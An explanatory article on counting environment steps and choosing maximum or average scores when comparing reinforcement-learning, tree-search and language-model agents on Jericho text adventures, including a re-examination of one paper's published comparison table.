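# Comparing game-playing agents that use very different numbers of environment steps

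## The agents, the games and the quantities being compared

Researchers who build game-playing agents usually compare them by running every agent on the same games and printing the scores side by side. The agents in such a table may have had very different amounts of play. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, compare eleven agents on ten text adventures from a benchmark called Jericho. Above the scores they print how many steps each agent took in the game:

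| Agents | How they play | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| KG-A2C | reinforcement learning | 1,600,000 |
| DRRN | reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 |
| XTX | reinforcement learning | 800,000 |
| MC-LAVE, MC-DML | tree search | about 400,000 |
| RC-DQN | reinforcement learning | 100,000 |
| ReAct, Reflexion, ICRL, IGE, GLoW | language model | 1,000 |

The largest step count is 1,600 times the smallest. If an agent with 1,000 steps and an agent with a million reach the same score, they look equal even though one needed a thousand times as much play. If the agent with a million steps scores higher, it may have a better method or may only have had more attempts. Jericho does not include the number of actions in its score, as ARC-AGI-3 and some other benchmarks do, so readers of the table have to take the step counts into account themselves.

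### Steps, episodes, runs and scores

An environment step is one action sent to the game and the game's response. In a text adventure, the action is a short command such as "take lantern". *EMemBench* (2026) describes the response in Jericho as a passage of text, a reward and a flag that marks whether the game has ended. The reward is the number of points the command gained or lost.

An episode is one play of the game, from a start state to death, completion or a step limit. A run is one repetition of an agent's whole learning or search process. Each run has its own random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. The interaction budget is the total number of environment steps an agent may use, over all its episodes, before it is scored. Kim and Hwang give ReAct, the simplest of their language-model agents, 20 episodes of 50 steps in each run, for a budget of 20 × 50 =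 1,000 steps. They repeat this with three seeds.

A researcher can report several different scores from one run. *Meta-TTL* (2026), a paper on agents whose instructions change between episodes, reports scores of 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25 points for six successive episodes of the Jericho game Balances.

- The maximum score is the highest score reached at any moment of the run, here 25.
- The average score is the mean over a stated set of episodes. Over all six it is 100 ÷ 6, or about 16.7.
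- The final score is the score on the counter when an episode ends. It is 10 for the first episode and 25 for the last.

The maximum and final scores can also differ within one episode, because some games take points away. An agent that reaches 40 points and then loses 10 for dying has a maximum score of 40 and a final score of 30.

In reinforcement learning, the average score usually covers the end of training. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, the paper that introduced Jericho, average over the last hundred episodes, which leaves out the poor play at the start. Tuyls, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games*, describe a substantial gap between maximum and average scores in these games. They trace it to agents that reach a promising part of the game once and then cannot find their way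 back. The average is a better measure of whether an agent gets there regularly, because a single success is enough to raise the maximum.

### Jericho and Zork1

Jericho is software that connects an agent to text adventures that people wrote for human players. It passes the agent's commands to the game, returns the game's text and tracks the score. It can also save a position and restore it. Hausknecht and colleagues tested their agents on 32 games, and *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses 54.

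The game that comes up most often is Zork1. It began at MIT in 1977, and the company Infocom released it in 1980, as *Playing With AI* (2026) recounts. The player searches an underground empire for treasure, past a troll and through mazes and dark rooms, and can earn at most 350 points. Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, took the following figures from walkthroughs, which are lists of commands that complete a game:

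| Game | Maximum score | Walkthrough length in steps | Average steps per reward | Longest stretch between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 350 | 396 | 9.1 | 51 |
| Deephome | 300 | 327 | 5.9 | 53 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 364 | 3.7 | 45 |
| Balances | 50 | 122 | 13.4 | 54 |
| Detective | 360 | 51 | 2.0 | 5 |

A budget of 1,000 steps therefore covers almost twenty complete plays of Detective but only two and a half of Zork1.

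Researchers call the rewards in a game like Zork1 sparse because most commands earn nothing, including many that the player must give to progress. Shi and colleagues describe a position where the player stands above a trapdoor. Opening it leads immediately to points and then to death in the dark. Taking the lantern earns nothing, but the player can't get far without it. Hausknecht and colleagues also ran an agent that picked at random from eleven stock commands, such as "north" and "take all", and it averaged 0 points on Zork1.

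The number of possible commands is a further obstacle. Zork1 accepts 237 command patterns with up to two blanks and has a vocabulary of 697 words, so there are about 115 million ways to fill in a pattern (237 × 697²). Nearly all of them are nonsense or have no effect. Jericho can instead supply a valid-action list, which contains the commands that would change the current game state. To make the list, the software saves the position, tries each candidate command on the objects at hand, checks whether anything in the game world has changed, and restores the position. The list averages about 16 commands along the Zork1 walkthrough. It occasionally misses a valid command because some changes do not show up in the part of the game's memory that Jericho checks.

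Choosing from a list of 16 commands is far easier than writing one from scratch. Hausknecht and colleagues call the list a "handicap", meaning help given to the player, and ask researchers to report its use. Kim and Hwang say that every agent in their table has the list, though their language-model agents receive it as a suggestion and may type something else. Cui and colleagues withhold it, arguing that a player inside the game has no access to such information.

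Papers also differ in how long an episode may last. Hausknecht and colleagues end episodes after 100 valid steps, not counting commands that have no effect. Cui and colleagues end them after 100 steps in their main tests. Kim and Hwang use 50-step episodes, as does *Meta-TTL*. *PriorZero* (2026) limits episodes to 50 steps in Acorn Court, 100 in Detective and OmniQuest, and 500 in Zork1.

These limits directly affect the score. The Zork1 walkthrough that Cui and colleagues followed earned 63 of the game's 350 points (18%) by step 50, 102 (29.1%) by step 100 and all 350 by step 400. A player with only 50 or 100 steps might beat those first two figures by collecting points in a better order, since a walkthrough is meant to finish the game. Still, an agent that scores 60 points in a 50-step episode nearly matches the walkthrough, while one that scores 60 in a 500-step episode got stuck early.

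### Why the agents need such different numbers of steps

Reinforcement-learning agents learn from reward. DRRN, short for Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, is the standard example. It reads the game's text and each command on the valid-action list, and for every command it computes a value Q(o, a): an estimate of the total future reward if the agent gives command a after observation o, with later rewards counting for less. It then picks a command at random, with better odds for higher values. The program stores what happened and later adjusts the network to shrink the squared error

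(r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a))²

Here r is the reward that followed, o′ is the next observation, the maximum is over the commands available at o′, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The value of a command should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next command.

Hausknecht and colleagues print a game that shows the result of this training. On the opening screen of Zork1, the network assigns "open mailbox" a value of 15.78. The command earns no points, and the best command on the next screen has a value of 17.54. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 17.54 = 15.79, almost exactly the network's value.

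This way of learning takes a great many steps. The network starts with no information about what lanterns or trapdoors do, so the agent has to find each reward by trial and error. Each update then carries information about that reward back by only one command. Where 51 steps separate one reward from the next, a long chain of estimates has to change before the agent acts differently at the start of the chain, and the agent has to revisit those positions many times. XTX, the agent of Tuyls and colleagues, is designed to waste fewer steps. It starts each episode by imitating its own most successful past episodes and begins to explore once it is back at the edge of the territory it has reached before, but it still took 800,000 steps.

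Tree search spends its steps on looking ahead. Before each real move the agent restores the current position again and again and tries out continuations in a copy of the game. A step taken in such a copy is a simulator call. One simulation in MC-DML, the agent of Shi and colleagues, goes through four phases:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising commands through the part of the tree it has already built.
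2. Expansion. When it reaches a command it has not tried, it adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. Simulation. From there it plays random commands up to a depth limit and adds up the discounted reward.
4. Backup. It passes the result back along the path and updates the average value and the visit count of every command on it.

During selection the program takes the command with the highest value of

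Q(s, a) + C · π(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of command a so far, N(s) and N(s, a) are the numbers of visits to the position and to the command, and C is a constant. π(a|s) is a prior probability, which MC-DML gets from a language model. The second half of the formula is a bonus for likely commands that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the command.

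In the trapdoor position reported by Shi and colleagues, seven commands were available. The program runs 50 simulations per available command, so it ran 350 in total, and 252 of them went to "take lantern". That command ended with an average result of 14.26 and a bonus of 0.8. "Open trap" had 21 visits, an average of 4.41 and a bonus of 6.8, which was too small to make the search return to it, and the agent took the lantern. Zork1 typically has 16 available commands, so the same rule requires 800 simulations before each real move, and each simulation consists of many simulator calls.

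Language-model agents start with knowledge learned from text, so they don't need trial and error to connect lanterns with dark cellars. The model receives the game's latest message, usually with some of the history, and replies with a command. In the agents that Kim and Hwang test, play does not change the network. Whatever the agent learns during a run goes into the text that the model receives: Reflexion adds the model's written comments on earlier episodes, ICRL adds the earlier episodes with their rewards, and IGE and GLoW keep an archive of positions worth returning to.

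Each step is expensive because every command requires a call to a large model, and the operator pays for each token, a word or piece of a word that the model processes. If the prompt contains the whole episode so far, as it does in *Playing With AI*, the cost per step grows as the episode goes on. If each turn adds 100 tokens, the prompts total 127,500 tokens over a 50-step episode and about 12.5 million over a 500-step episode, almost a hundred times as many for ten times the steps. Providers often charge less for text that a prompt repeats, which reduces this effect. Kim and Hwang chose 1,000 steps as a compromise between performance and the price of the calls, so the limit does not show how many steps the agents could have put to use.

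Some agents combine these families. MC-DML uses a language model within a tree search, and *PriorZero* trains a language model on the value estimates of a second network, which learns to model the game.

More steps can raise the score even when the agent and the games stay the same. In runs from 2026, Cui and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play their 54 Jericho games for 500 steps, five times each. It had earned an average of 24.9% of the available points after 100 steps and 66.9% after 500. In a table without step counts, the two scores would look like they came from very different models, although the step budgets differ only by a factor of five.

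## How to count the steps each agent used

A column of step counts is useful only if every entry counts the same thing, and the entries in Kim and Hwang's table don't. XTX's 800,000 steps are moves in games it played from the opening screen. The figure of about 400,000 for the two tree-search agents must be almost all simulator calls, since a tree search makes few real moves. GLoW's 1,000 steps seem to leave out the actions that return the agent to positions it reached earlier. The papers give enough settings to estimate comparable counts.

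### A procedure for all three families

A researcher can count steps by logging every command that reaches the game program, which always executes a command and returns a response. The agents themselves work too differently to count steps inside them. The researcher can then label each command by purpose and total the commands under each label for each run.

1. Played moves. Add up the steps of all episodes, including training episodes and episodes that ended in an early death.
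2. Simulator calls. Add every step that the agent takes in a copy or a restored position while it plans.
3. Return actions. Add every action that repeats a recorded route to an earlier position. If the program restores a saved position instead, log the number of restores and how many actions deep each position lay.
4. Helper commands. Count the commands that the software sends on the agent's behalf, such as an automatic "look" or the tests behind a valid-action list.
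5. Earlier steps. Count the play that went into training data or into the choice of settings before the run began.

The first three should be added into one total, and an interaction budget should limit that total. In each of them, the agent acts and the game responds with text and reward. Return actions are the least obvious case, because in a game without randomness the agent learns nothing new from them. But they are still actions sent to the game, and an agent that cannot replay a recorded route has to use steps to find its way back. Helper commands and earlier steps are better counted separately, for reasons given below.

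Some agents plan using a neural network that has learned to predict the game. The steps they imagine while planning don't count toward the total because they don't run the game. The total already includes the game steps used to train the network.

Running copies of a game in parallel shortens the experiment but doesn't reduce the number of steps. If an agent plays eight copies at once for 100,000 steps each, it has used 800,000 steps. If a paper reports only "100,000 steps", readers can't tell whether that is the total or the count per copy, so they could be wrong by a factor of eight.

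### Simulator calls in tree search

Suppose a tree-search agent runs 500 simulations before each move, each simulation is 10 actions deep, and the game lasts 50 moves. The agent takes 500 × 10 × 50 = 250,000 simulator steps. Counting only the moves played would leave out 5,000 simulator steps per move.

The pseudocode in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) shows where such calls come from. Before each real move, the program simulates N games from the current position, averages the results for each first action, and executes the action with the best average. The total number of calls depends heavily on how long the simulated games are. If the example's 500 simulations per move ran to the end of the 50-move game, each would take 50 actions at the first move and 1 at the last, for a total of 500 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 637,500 calls.

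The appendix by Shi and colleagues gives most of these numbers for MC-DML. The program runs 50 simulations per valid action, each 10 actions deep at first. If the best command still has a value of 0, the program repeats the whole search at a depth of 30. Zork1 averages 15.96 valid actions, so one ordinary search takes up to 50 × 15.96 × 10 = 7,980 calls.

Shi and colleagues mention "the given number of steps" without saying how many real moves that was, and Kim and Hwang do not explain their figure. A limit of 50 moves is only a guess, but it would give 7,980 × 50 = 399,000 calls, which is very close to "about 400,000". MC-DML's scores are also compatible with that limit. It averages 48.66 points on Zork1, where the walkthrough has 63 by step 50, and it completes Pentari, whose walkthrough takes 49 steps.

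The same arithmetic gives very different totals for other games:

| Game | Average valid actions | Simulations per move | Calls over 50 moves at depth 10 | Calls if every search repeats at depth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentari | 5.16 | 258 | 129,000 | 516,000 |
| Detective | 7.16 | 358 | 179,000 | 716,000 |
| Zork1 | 15.96 | 798 | 399,000 | 1,596,000 |
| Deephome | 19.47 | 974 | 486,750 | 1,947,000 |
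| Ztuu | 33.96 | 1,698 | 849,000 | 3,396,000 |

These are upper estimates for each depth, since a simulation stops early if the player dies. Even so, no single figure can be right for every game in the table. The repeated searches also affect scores. When Shi and colleagues replaced the variable depth with a fixed depth for each game, MC-DML's average on Ztuu fell from 23.67 points to 7.8, while its average on Zork1 hardly changed. Ztuu also has the most valid actions of the five games, so deep searches use the most steps in the game where they help most.

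The figure for MC-LAVE has a larger problem. MC-LAVE, from *Monte-Carlo Planning and Learning with Language Action Value Estimates* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2021), alternates between tree search and learning. In each round, its code runs separate planning sessions, merges their results and trains two networks on them. The next round of planning uses those networks. Shi and colleagues report four rounds of 25 sessions, or 100 in all.

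Shi and colleagues say that their search settings follow this earlier work, so a session of MC-LAVE probably makes about as many calls as a session of MC-DML. At 399,000 calls each, 100 sessions would take 39.9 million. MC-LAVE may have used a different search depth, which would change the total in proportion.

Kim and Hwang report a Zork1 score of 45.2 for MC-LAVE, which is its score after the fourth round. Tree search in the first round averaged 30.4. Their table therefore seems to pair the score from 100 sessions with the step count of one. This hides an advantage of MC-DML, which scores 48.66 without any rounds of learning. If every session were counted, MC-DML would need roughly a hundredth of the steps that MC-LAVE needs, but the table shows the two as equal.

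The word "seed" in Jang and colleagues' code can also mislead readers. Each planning session has its own seed number, but all the sessions in a round feed the same networks. The 25 seeds belong to one run, so their steps have to be added together.

### Returning to an earlier position

GLoW picks a promising position from its archive, returns to it by replaying the recorded actions, and explores from there in episodes of 50 steps. Kim and Hwang give GLoW a budget of 1,000 steps, which is 20 full episodes. If 19 of those episodes began with a 40-action replay, the true count, including the replayed actions, would be 1,000 + 19 × 40 = 1,760 steps.

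With the default settings, the number of replays is slightly lower. GLoW explores three times from each position it selects. At first the archive contains only the opening position, so the first three episodes need no replay. The other 17 could add 17 × 40 = 680 actions, for a total of 1,680. If the agent died early in some episodes, there would be room for more episodes and more replays.

Kim and Hwang do not say whether replays count toward the budget, but one of their formulas narrows the possibilities. They calculate the minimum number of times that GLoW selects a new position as

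m = ⌊B / (s · n)⌋ − 1

where B is the budget of 1,000 steps, s is the episode length of 50 and n is the number of episodes per selected position. For n = 1 this gives 19. If the program charged replays to the budget on top of the 50-step episodes, there would not be enough steps for 19 selections, and 19 could not be the minimum. Either the replays are free or they take place within the 50 steps.

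GLoW's score on Zork1 makes it more likely that replayed steps were not counted. Its maximum score averages 73.0 over three runs, 10 more than the walkthrough has by step 50, so the agent has probably gone more than 50 steps from the opening screen. This evidence is only suggestive, because a better order of play could perhaps earn as much in 50 steps. In *Dual-Scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, a later version of the work, Kim and Hwang repeat the claim that GLoW needs 100 to 800 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning.

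A count of 1,680 would lower that claim to about 60 to 476 times, which is still a very large difference. The higher count matters more for the comparison with other language-model agents. ReAct, Reflexion and ICRL start each episode at the beginning of the game, so their count of 1,000 steps is complete. With 1,680 steps they could play 33 episodes instead of 20. IGE also returns to archived positions, so its count has the same gap as GLoW's.

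XTX's step count includes the steps it takes to return to earlier states before exploring. In Tuyls and colleagues' method, a network trained to imitate ten past episodes plays until it matches their best score or the agent has taken as many steps as the longest of them. The episode limit is the length of that longest episode plus 50 steps, which leaves at least 50 for exploration.

If the longest episode had 150 steps, a new episode would have up to 200, and as many as 150 of them would go into the return trip. Counting only exploration would then reduce XTX's 800,000 steps to 200,000. So there are two consistent ways to compare XTX with GLoW, using these assumed lengths:

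- With return trips on both sides, the counts are 800,000 and 1,680, a ratio of about 476.
- Without return trips on either side, they are 200,000 and 1,000, a ratio of 200.

The published ratio of 800 includes the return trips of one agent and leaves out those of the other.

### Planning and learning on Atari

Researchers working with Atari 2600 games met this problem much earlier. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced software that lets agents play those games in an emulator, and it reported results for learning agents and planning agents separately. The learning agents could only play forward and improved from one episode to the next. Before each move, the planning agents could save the emulator's state, try out sequences of actions and restore the state, but they learned nothing that carried over to the next game.

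Keeping the two apart is useful in practice because a planning agent needs a perfect copy of the game whenever it plays, while a trained network can play without one. A planning agent's high score is good evidence about its search, but little evidence of how the agent would do where moves can't be undone. MC-DML and MC-LAVE are planning agents in this sense, and most of the other agents in Kim and Hwang's table are not.

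Atari papers also count in a different unit, the emulator frame. The emulator produces 60 frames per second of play, and an agent usually holds each action for four or five frames. A common training budget of 200 million frames therefore means 50 million actions at four frames each, or 40 million at five. Anyone comparing a frame count with Jericho steps has to divide it by the number of frames per action first. ARC-AGI-3 has its own definition of an action, which also needs checking before a comparison.

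The original emulator had no randomness, so the same actions from the same start always led to the same result. An agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of actions without reacting to the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) recommended "sticky actions", which means that with a probability of 25% the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A memorised sequence then soon goes wrong because the emulator no longer carries out every action in it as planned.

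Go-Explore, the method on which GLoW and IGE build, set off a dispute over these rules. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and described it in a 2019 paper. It has two phases:

1. The program keeps an archive of positions and prefers those it has rarely visited. It restores one of them in the emulator, takes about a hundred mostly random actions and adds any new positions to the archive.
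2. It then trains a network to reproduce the best routes, with random disturbances during training so that the network learns to recover from them.

The trained network averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where many earlier agents had scored almost nothing. Critics objected that other agents could not restore saved states. They also pointed out that the first results came from tests without sticky actions.

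Ecoffet and colleagues replied that the final network plays without restoring archived positions, and they published new results from tests with sticky actions. They argued that a method may use a simulator during training if one is available, as it often is in robotics, as long as the finished agent copes with randomness. In 2021 they added a version in which a network plays its way back to archived positions.

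The reply is a good answer to the objection that the agent had merely memorised a route, but it does not make the step counts comparable. Suppose an archived position lies 1,000 actions from the start. If the program restores that position and takes 100 actions, it uses 100 steps. If it replays the route first, it uses 1,100 steps for the same exploration. Go-Explore's runs used billions of frames, and each billion is 250 million actions at four frames per action. Even without return trips, it used far more play than any agent in the Jericho table.

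Restoring and replaying both require a game that lets the agent return to past positions. Tuyls and colleagues note that Go-Explore in its original form is limited to games without randomness, where any past position is easy to revisit. They tested XTX, which does not have this limit, on a version of Zork1 with random events. Its average score fell from 103.4 to 67.7, still above the 41.3 of the best competing agent in that setting. GLoW's recorded routes could fail in such a version, and each failed return would use up steps.

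### Commands that the agent does not choose

Jericho lists a command as valid only after testing it, so a list of 16 commands takes at least 16 tests. At that rate, GLoW's 1,000 steps involve at least 16,000 tests and XTX's 800,000 steps at least 12.8 million. MC-DML also picks random valid commands in its simulations, so its 399,000 simulator calls require about 6.4 million tests unless the program stores the lists for positions it has already seen.

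Reporting these tests separately is more informative than adding them to the interaction total. The game executes a command for each test, so one could count them as steps, but the agent never sees the resulting text or reward. It learns only that the command would change something. Adding the tests would also make every agent's count about 17 times as high and hide the differences that the total is meant to show.

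Leaving the tests out of the step count altogether would be unfair to agents without a list of working commands, because they have to find out which commands work by typing them. If half of such an agent's commands have no effect, it gets 500 useful moves from 1,000 steps, while an agent with the list can use nearly all of them.

The contents of the list can matter more than the number of tests. Tuyls and colleagues found that Jericho's list lacked commands needed in some games, so they added them by hand from walkthroughs. XTX averaged 20.9 points on Ludicorp with the original list and 78.8 with the additions, and its average on Balances rose from 10.0 to 24.0. Kim and Hwang's table contains the higher figures, although they describe their own set-up as the standard Jericho interface. A log of helper commands should record where the list came from.

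Automatic "look" and "inventory" commands matter less. "Look" describes the player's surroundings, and "inventory" lists what the player is carrying. Tuyls and colleagues and Shi and colleagues have the software issue both commands at every step and add the results to the game's message. For XTX, that means 1.6 million extra commands. Kim and Hwang's agents have to type these commands themselves, so a language-model agent that looks around every tenth turn uses 100 of its 1,000 steps to do so. The usual count therefore understates how many commands the agents with automatic commands use.

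### Steps taken before the run

Most papers count from the first step of the reported run. Play that took place earlier can be larger than the run itself.

Tuyls and colleagues tuned one XTX setting for each game, the weight of a bonus for unfamiliar actions, and settled on values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2. They do not report how many trial runs this took. If they tried each of the four values once on a game, the search took 4 × 800,000 = 3.2 million steps for that game, four times the published figure.

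Kim and Hwang also tuned GLoW. They tested five values for the number of episodes per selected position, with three runs of each value on six games, and chose three episodes because it gave the best overall scores on those games. At 1,000 steps per run, this took 5 × 3 × 1,000 = 15,000 steps per game, or 5,000 per seed. XTX used 3.2 million steps, 640 times the per-seed figure, so counting the tuning steps does not change the overall comparison here.

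GLoW uses the same setting for all games, so someone who applies it to a new game can reuse that setting. XTX's setting differs from game to game, so a new game may need a new search. Steps spent tuning for an individual game are part of the total steps needed to reach the published score on that game.

Some agents learn only from play collected in advance. In *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments*, Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) train a language model on recorded Jericho games and then let it play. They made the recordings by following a walkthrough and taking 100 random steps at every 5% of its length. One pass through a game has about 20 such points, so it contains roughly 2,000 random steps.

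Reaching each point adds more steps. Zork1 has a 396-step walkthrough, so replaying it from the opening screen to each of 20 evenly spaced points would take 396 × 0.05 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 3,762 actions. The agent chose none of these actions, so its interaction total during learning is zero. A fair record would still include about 5,800 steps of collected play for one pass through Zork1, along with the fact that the data came from a complete solution of the game.

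### Which counts to report

No single number can replace this record, because readers want to know different things. Someone who plans to use an agent where every action has real consequences needs to know how many moves it played and whether it can work without saved positions. For someone with a fast simulator, simulator calls may take little time, and the quality of the final moves may matter most. A researcher who studies sample efficiency needs the total number of interactions.

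For one run on Zork1, the record for three of the agents would look like this, assuming 50 real moves for MC-DML and 40-action replays for GLoW.

| Count | XTX | MC-DML | GLoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played moves | 800,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Simulator calls | 0 | 399,000 to 1,596,000 | 0 |
| Return actions | included in played moves | 0 | 680 |
| Interaction total | 800,000 | about 400,000 to 1.6 million | 1,680 |
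| Restores of a saved position for planning | 0 | 39,900 to 79,800 | 0 |
| Automatic "look" and "inventory" | 1.6 million | at least 100 | 0 |
| Valid-action tests, at 16 per list | 12.8 million | 6.4 million or more | 16,000 |

It is uncertain whether XTX or MC-DML used more steps. According to Kim and Hwang's figures, MC-DML's tree search used half as many steps as XTX. But if MC-DML often had to repeat its search at the greater depth, it used more than XTX.

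Researchers who run their own comparison can avoid such ranges by putting a counter between the agent and the game and recording its totals with each score. The counter also has to cover restored and parallel copies of the game. If the game library builds the valid-action list internally, its tests may bypass the counter, so the researcher has to log the number of candidate commands separately. Researchers comparing published results have to work from the settings in the papers. If a setting is missing, a range with the assumption stated beside it is better than a single figure. For MC-DML on Zork1, this would be "399,000 to 1.6 million simulator calls, assuming 50 moves".

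## Maximum score or average score: checking a published comparison

Kim and Hwang list Zork1 scores of 73.0 for GLoW and 103.4 for XTX, each taken over three runs. GLoW's score is a maximum, while XTX's is an average over its last 100 training episodes. Tuyls and colleagues also report XTX's maximum score on Zork1, which is 152.7. GLoW is therefore about 80 points behind XTX when maximum scores are compared, rather than the roughly 30 points between the two listed scores.

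### What each score measures

An agent's maximum score can come from a single episode, while its average reflects how it usually plays. Tuyls and colleagues tested Inv-Dy, an agent that gets the same kind of bonus for unfamiliar actions as XTX but, unlike XTX, does not imitate its own best episodes. On Zork1 its maximum was 105.0 and its average was 44.1, so it had gone deep into the game without learning how to get back there. XTX's maximum was 45% higher than Inv-Dy's, and its average was 134% higher. Imitation mainly helped the agent repeat its good episodes, and most of that gain would be missing from a table that listed only maximum scores.

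The maximum is the right score when a single success is enough. GLoW ranks its recorded episodes by the highest score in each and outputs the best one at the end of a run. In a game without random events, anyone can replay that episode and earn the same points. The maximum also suits research on exploration, where the aim may be to find out whether an agent can get past a certain obstacle at all.

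The average is the right score when the agent has to keep playing, when failed attempts have serious consequences, or when the game has random events. Random events cut XTX's average on Zork1 by about a third but lowered its maximum by only 6%, from 152.7 to 143.0, because the agent still had a few very good episodes over a long run. A user could expect about 68 points per episode in that version of the game, which the maximum doesn't show.

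One unusual episode can determine a maximum. In the game Dragon, XTX reached a score of 127.0, although the official top score is 25. Tuyls and colleagues traced this to an integer underflow, a bug in which a counter drops below its lowest possible value and jumps to a very high one. A version of XTX that explores at random had a maximum of 126.0 but an average of 40.7. The bug is easy to notice here because the score is above the official limit, but a bug that added only a few points could go unnoticed.

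Averages from training have a different weakness, because the agent is still exploring during those episodes. XTX explores at the end of each episode, and in some games dying then loses points, so its average may be lower than what it would score by repeating its best known route. A separate test without exploration would measure that score more directly, but it takes additional steps.

### GLoW and XTX with maxima on both sides

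Kim and Hwang write that they report "maximum achieved scores" for each method. This is true of the five language-model agents, which they ran themselves. They copied most of the other scores from earlier papers, and those scores are often a different statistic. A reader can check this by looking up each score in its original paper. For XTX, all eight scores match the averages reported by Tuyls and colleagues, whose table lists the maxima in the neighbouring column.

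| Game | GLoW, maximum | XTX, average | XTX, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 73.0 | 103.4 | 152.7 |
| Deephome | 75.0 | 77.7 | 92.3 |
| Ludicorp | 73.7 | 78.8 | 91.0 |
| Enchanter | 61.7 | 52.0 | 66.7 |
| Zork3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Balances | 16.7 | 24.0 | 26.7 |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 49.6 | 60.0 |
| Detective | 310.0 | 312.2 | 340.0 |

GLoW beats XTX on Enchanter and Zork3 in the published comparison, but XTX is ahead on all eight games when both agents' maximum scores are compared. Kim and Hwang also write that GLoW nearly matches XTX on Deephome and Ludicorp, where the published gaps are 2.7 and 5.1 points. The gap between the maximum scores is 17.3 points on both games. Averaged over the eight games, GLoW earns 89% of XTX's score in the published comparison and 74% when the same statistic is used for both agents.

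The two papers may define the maximum slightly differently. Kim and Hwang take the highest score at any point in an episode. Tuyls and colleagues take the maximum "seen in any episode", which could mean the highest score at the end of an episode. If it does, XTX's peak scores within episodes may have been even higher, and using Kim and Hwang's definition for both agents would not improve GLoW's result relative to XTX's.

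Even when both agents are compared on maximum score, XTX has a far larger budget of environment steps. A maximum can only rise as an agent makes more attempts, so some of XTX's lead may come from that budget. The corrected table supports the claim that GLoW scores about three quarters as high as XTX with a tiny fraction of the environment steps. This claim is narrower than the published one, but the result is still notable. It doesn't depend on GLoW's five-point lead on Enchanter, which means little because scores on that game varied widely between runs.

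Researchers could also compare the two agents' average scores, but Kim and Hwang do not report an average for GLoW. ReAct's average could come from games already played, because all 20 episodes begin at the opening screen. Most of GLoW's episodes begin at archived positions, so their average would partly measure the quality of the archive. An episode that begins at a position with 40 points can end with 40 points even if the agent achieves nothing new.

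To get a usable average for GLoW, a researcher would have to let it play new games from the opening screen after its 1,000 steps, without further learning. Twenty games of 50 steps each would take 1,000 more steps, and 100 games would take 5,000 more. A 50-step limit would be too short if the best known position is more than 50 steps from the start. The limit would have to include the steps needed to return to that position, as XTX's does.

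### Commands added to XTX's games

XTX's lead on all eight games holds only for the versions of the games that supplied the figures in the table. The commands that Tuyls and colleagues added by hand affect six of the eight games, all except Zork1 and Detective. Their paper also has results with Jericho's original valid-action lists:

| Game | GLoW, maximum | XTX, maximum with added commands | XTX, maximum with original list |
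|---|---|---|---|
| Ludicorp | 73.7 | 91.0 | 23.0 |
| Balances | 16.7 | 26.7 | 10.0 |
| Enchanter | 61.7 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| Deephome | 75.0 | 92.3 | 93.7 |
| Zork3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

With the original lists, GLoW leads on Ludicorp, Balances and Enchanter, and XTX leads on the other five games, including Zork1 and Detective. So the choice of game version changes the winner on three of the eight games.

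The missing commands seem to have stopped every agent at the same place on Ludicorp and on Balances. Four of the five agents that Tuyls and colleagues ran on Ludicorp with the original list had a maximum score of exactly 23.0 in every run, and the fifth averaged 21.0. On Balances, all five stopped at 10.0. The effect is clearest on Library, where all five agents reached 21 points with the original list and 30, the full score, with the additions.

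GLoW probably got past the obstacle on Ludicorp because it can type commands that are not on the list. An agent restricted to the original list can't pass it, however well it plays. XTX can pass it with added commands, but its researchers took those from walkthroughs, while GLoW had to generate its own. It is also possible that Kim and Hwang used a newer version of Jericho that lists some of the missing commands. XTX is therefore at a disadvantage with the original list but has more help than GLoW with the added commands. A fair test would give both agents the same list and the same freedom to type, but neither paper includes one. Until someone runs such a test, a table should show both versions of XTX.

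Missing commands do not explain the result on Enchanter. With the original list, two simpler agents, DRRN and Inv-Dy, reached maximum scores of 70.0 and 73.3, well above XTX's 36.7. Both scores are also above GLoW's 61.7, so GLoW does not have the highest score on Enchanter in either version of the game.

### An outdated score for DRRN

The DRRN column has an additional problem. Its ten scores are the 2019 averages of Hausknecht and colleagues, from five runs per game. Tuyls and colleagues ran DRRN again with a newer version of Jericho, and it did much better on several games. Kim and Hwang used the newer paper for XTX's scores but kept the 2019 scores for DRRN. The following figures are all for games without added commands:

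| Game | GLoW, maximum | DRRN, 2019 average | DRRN, rerun average | DRRN, rerun maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 73.0 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 55.0 |
| Deephome | 75.0 | 1 | 57.9 | 68.7 |
| Ludicorp | 73.7 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 23.0 |
| Enchanter | 61.7 | 20.0 | 46.1 | 70.0 |
| Zork3 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Balances | 16.7 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 27.2 | 43.4 | 58.3 |
| Detective | 310.0 | 197.8 | 289.9 | 320.0 |

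In the published comparison, GLoW beats DRRN on all eight of these games. Against DRRN's maximum score in the rerun, GLoW wins four and loses four. This correction matters more than the one for XTX because DRRN is one of the oldest and simplest agents in the table. DRRN again had far more steps than GLoW.

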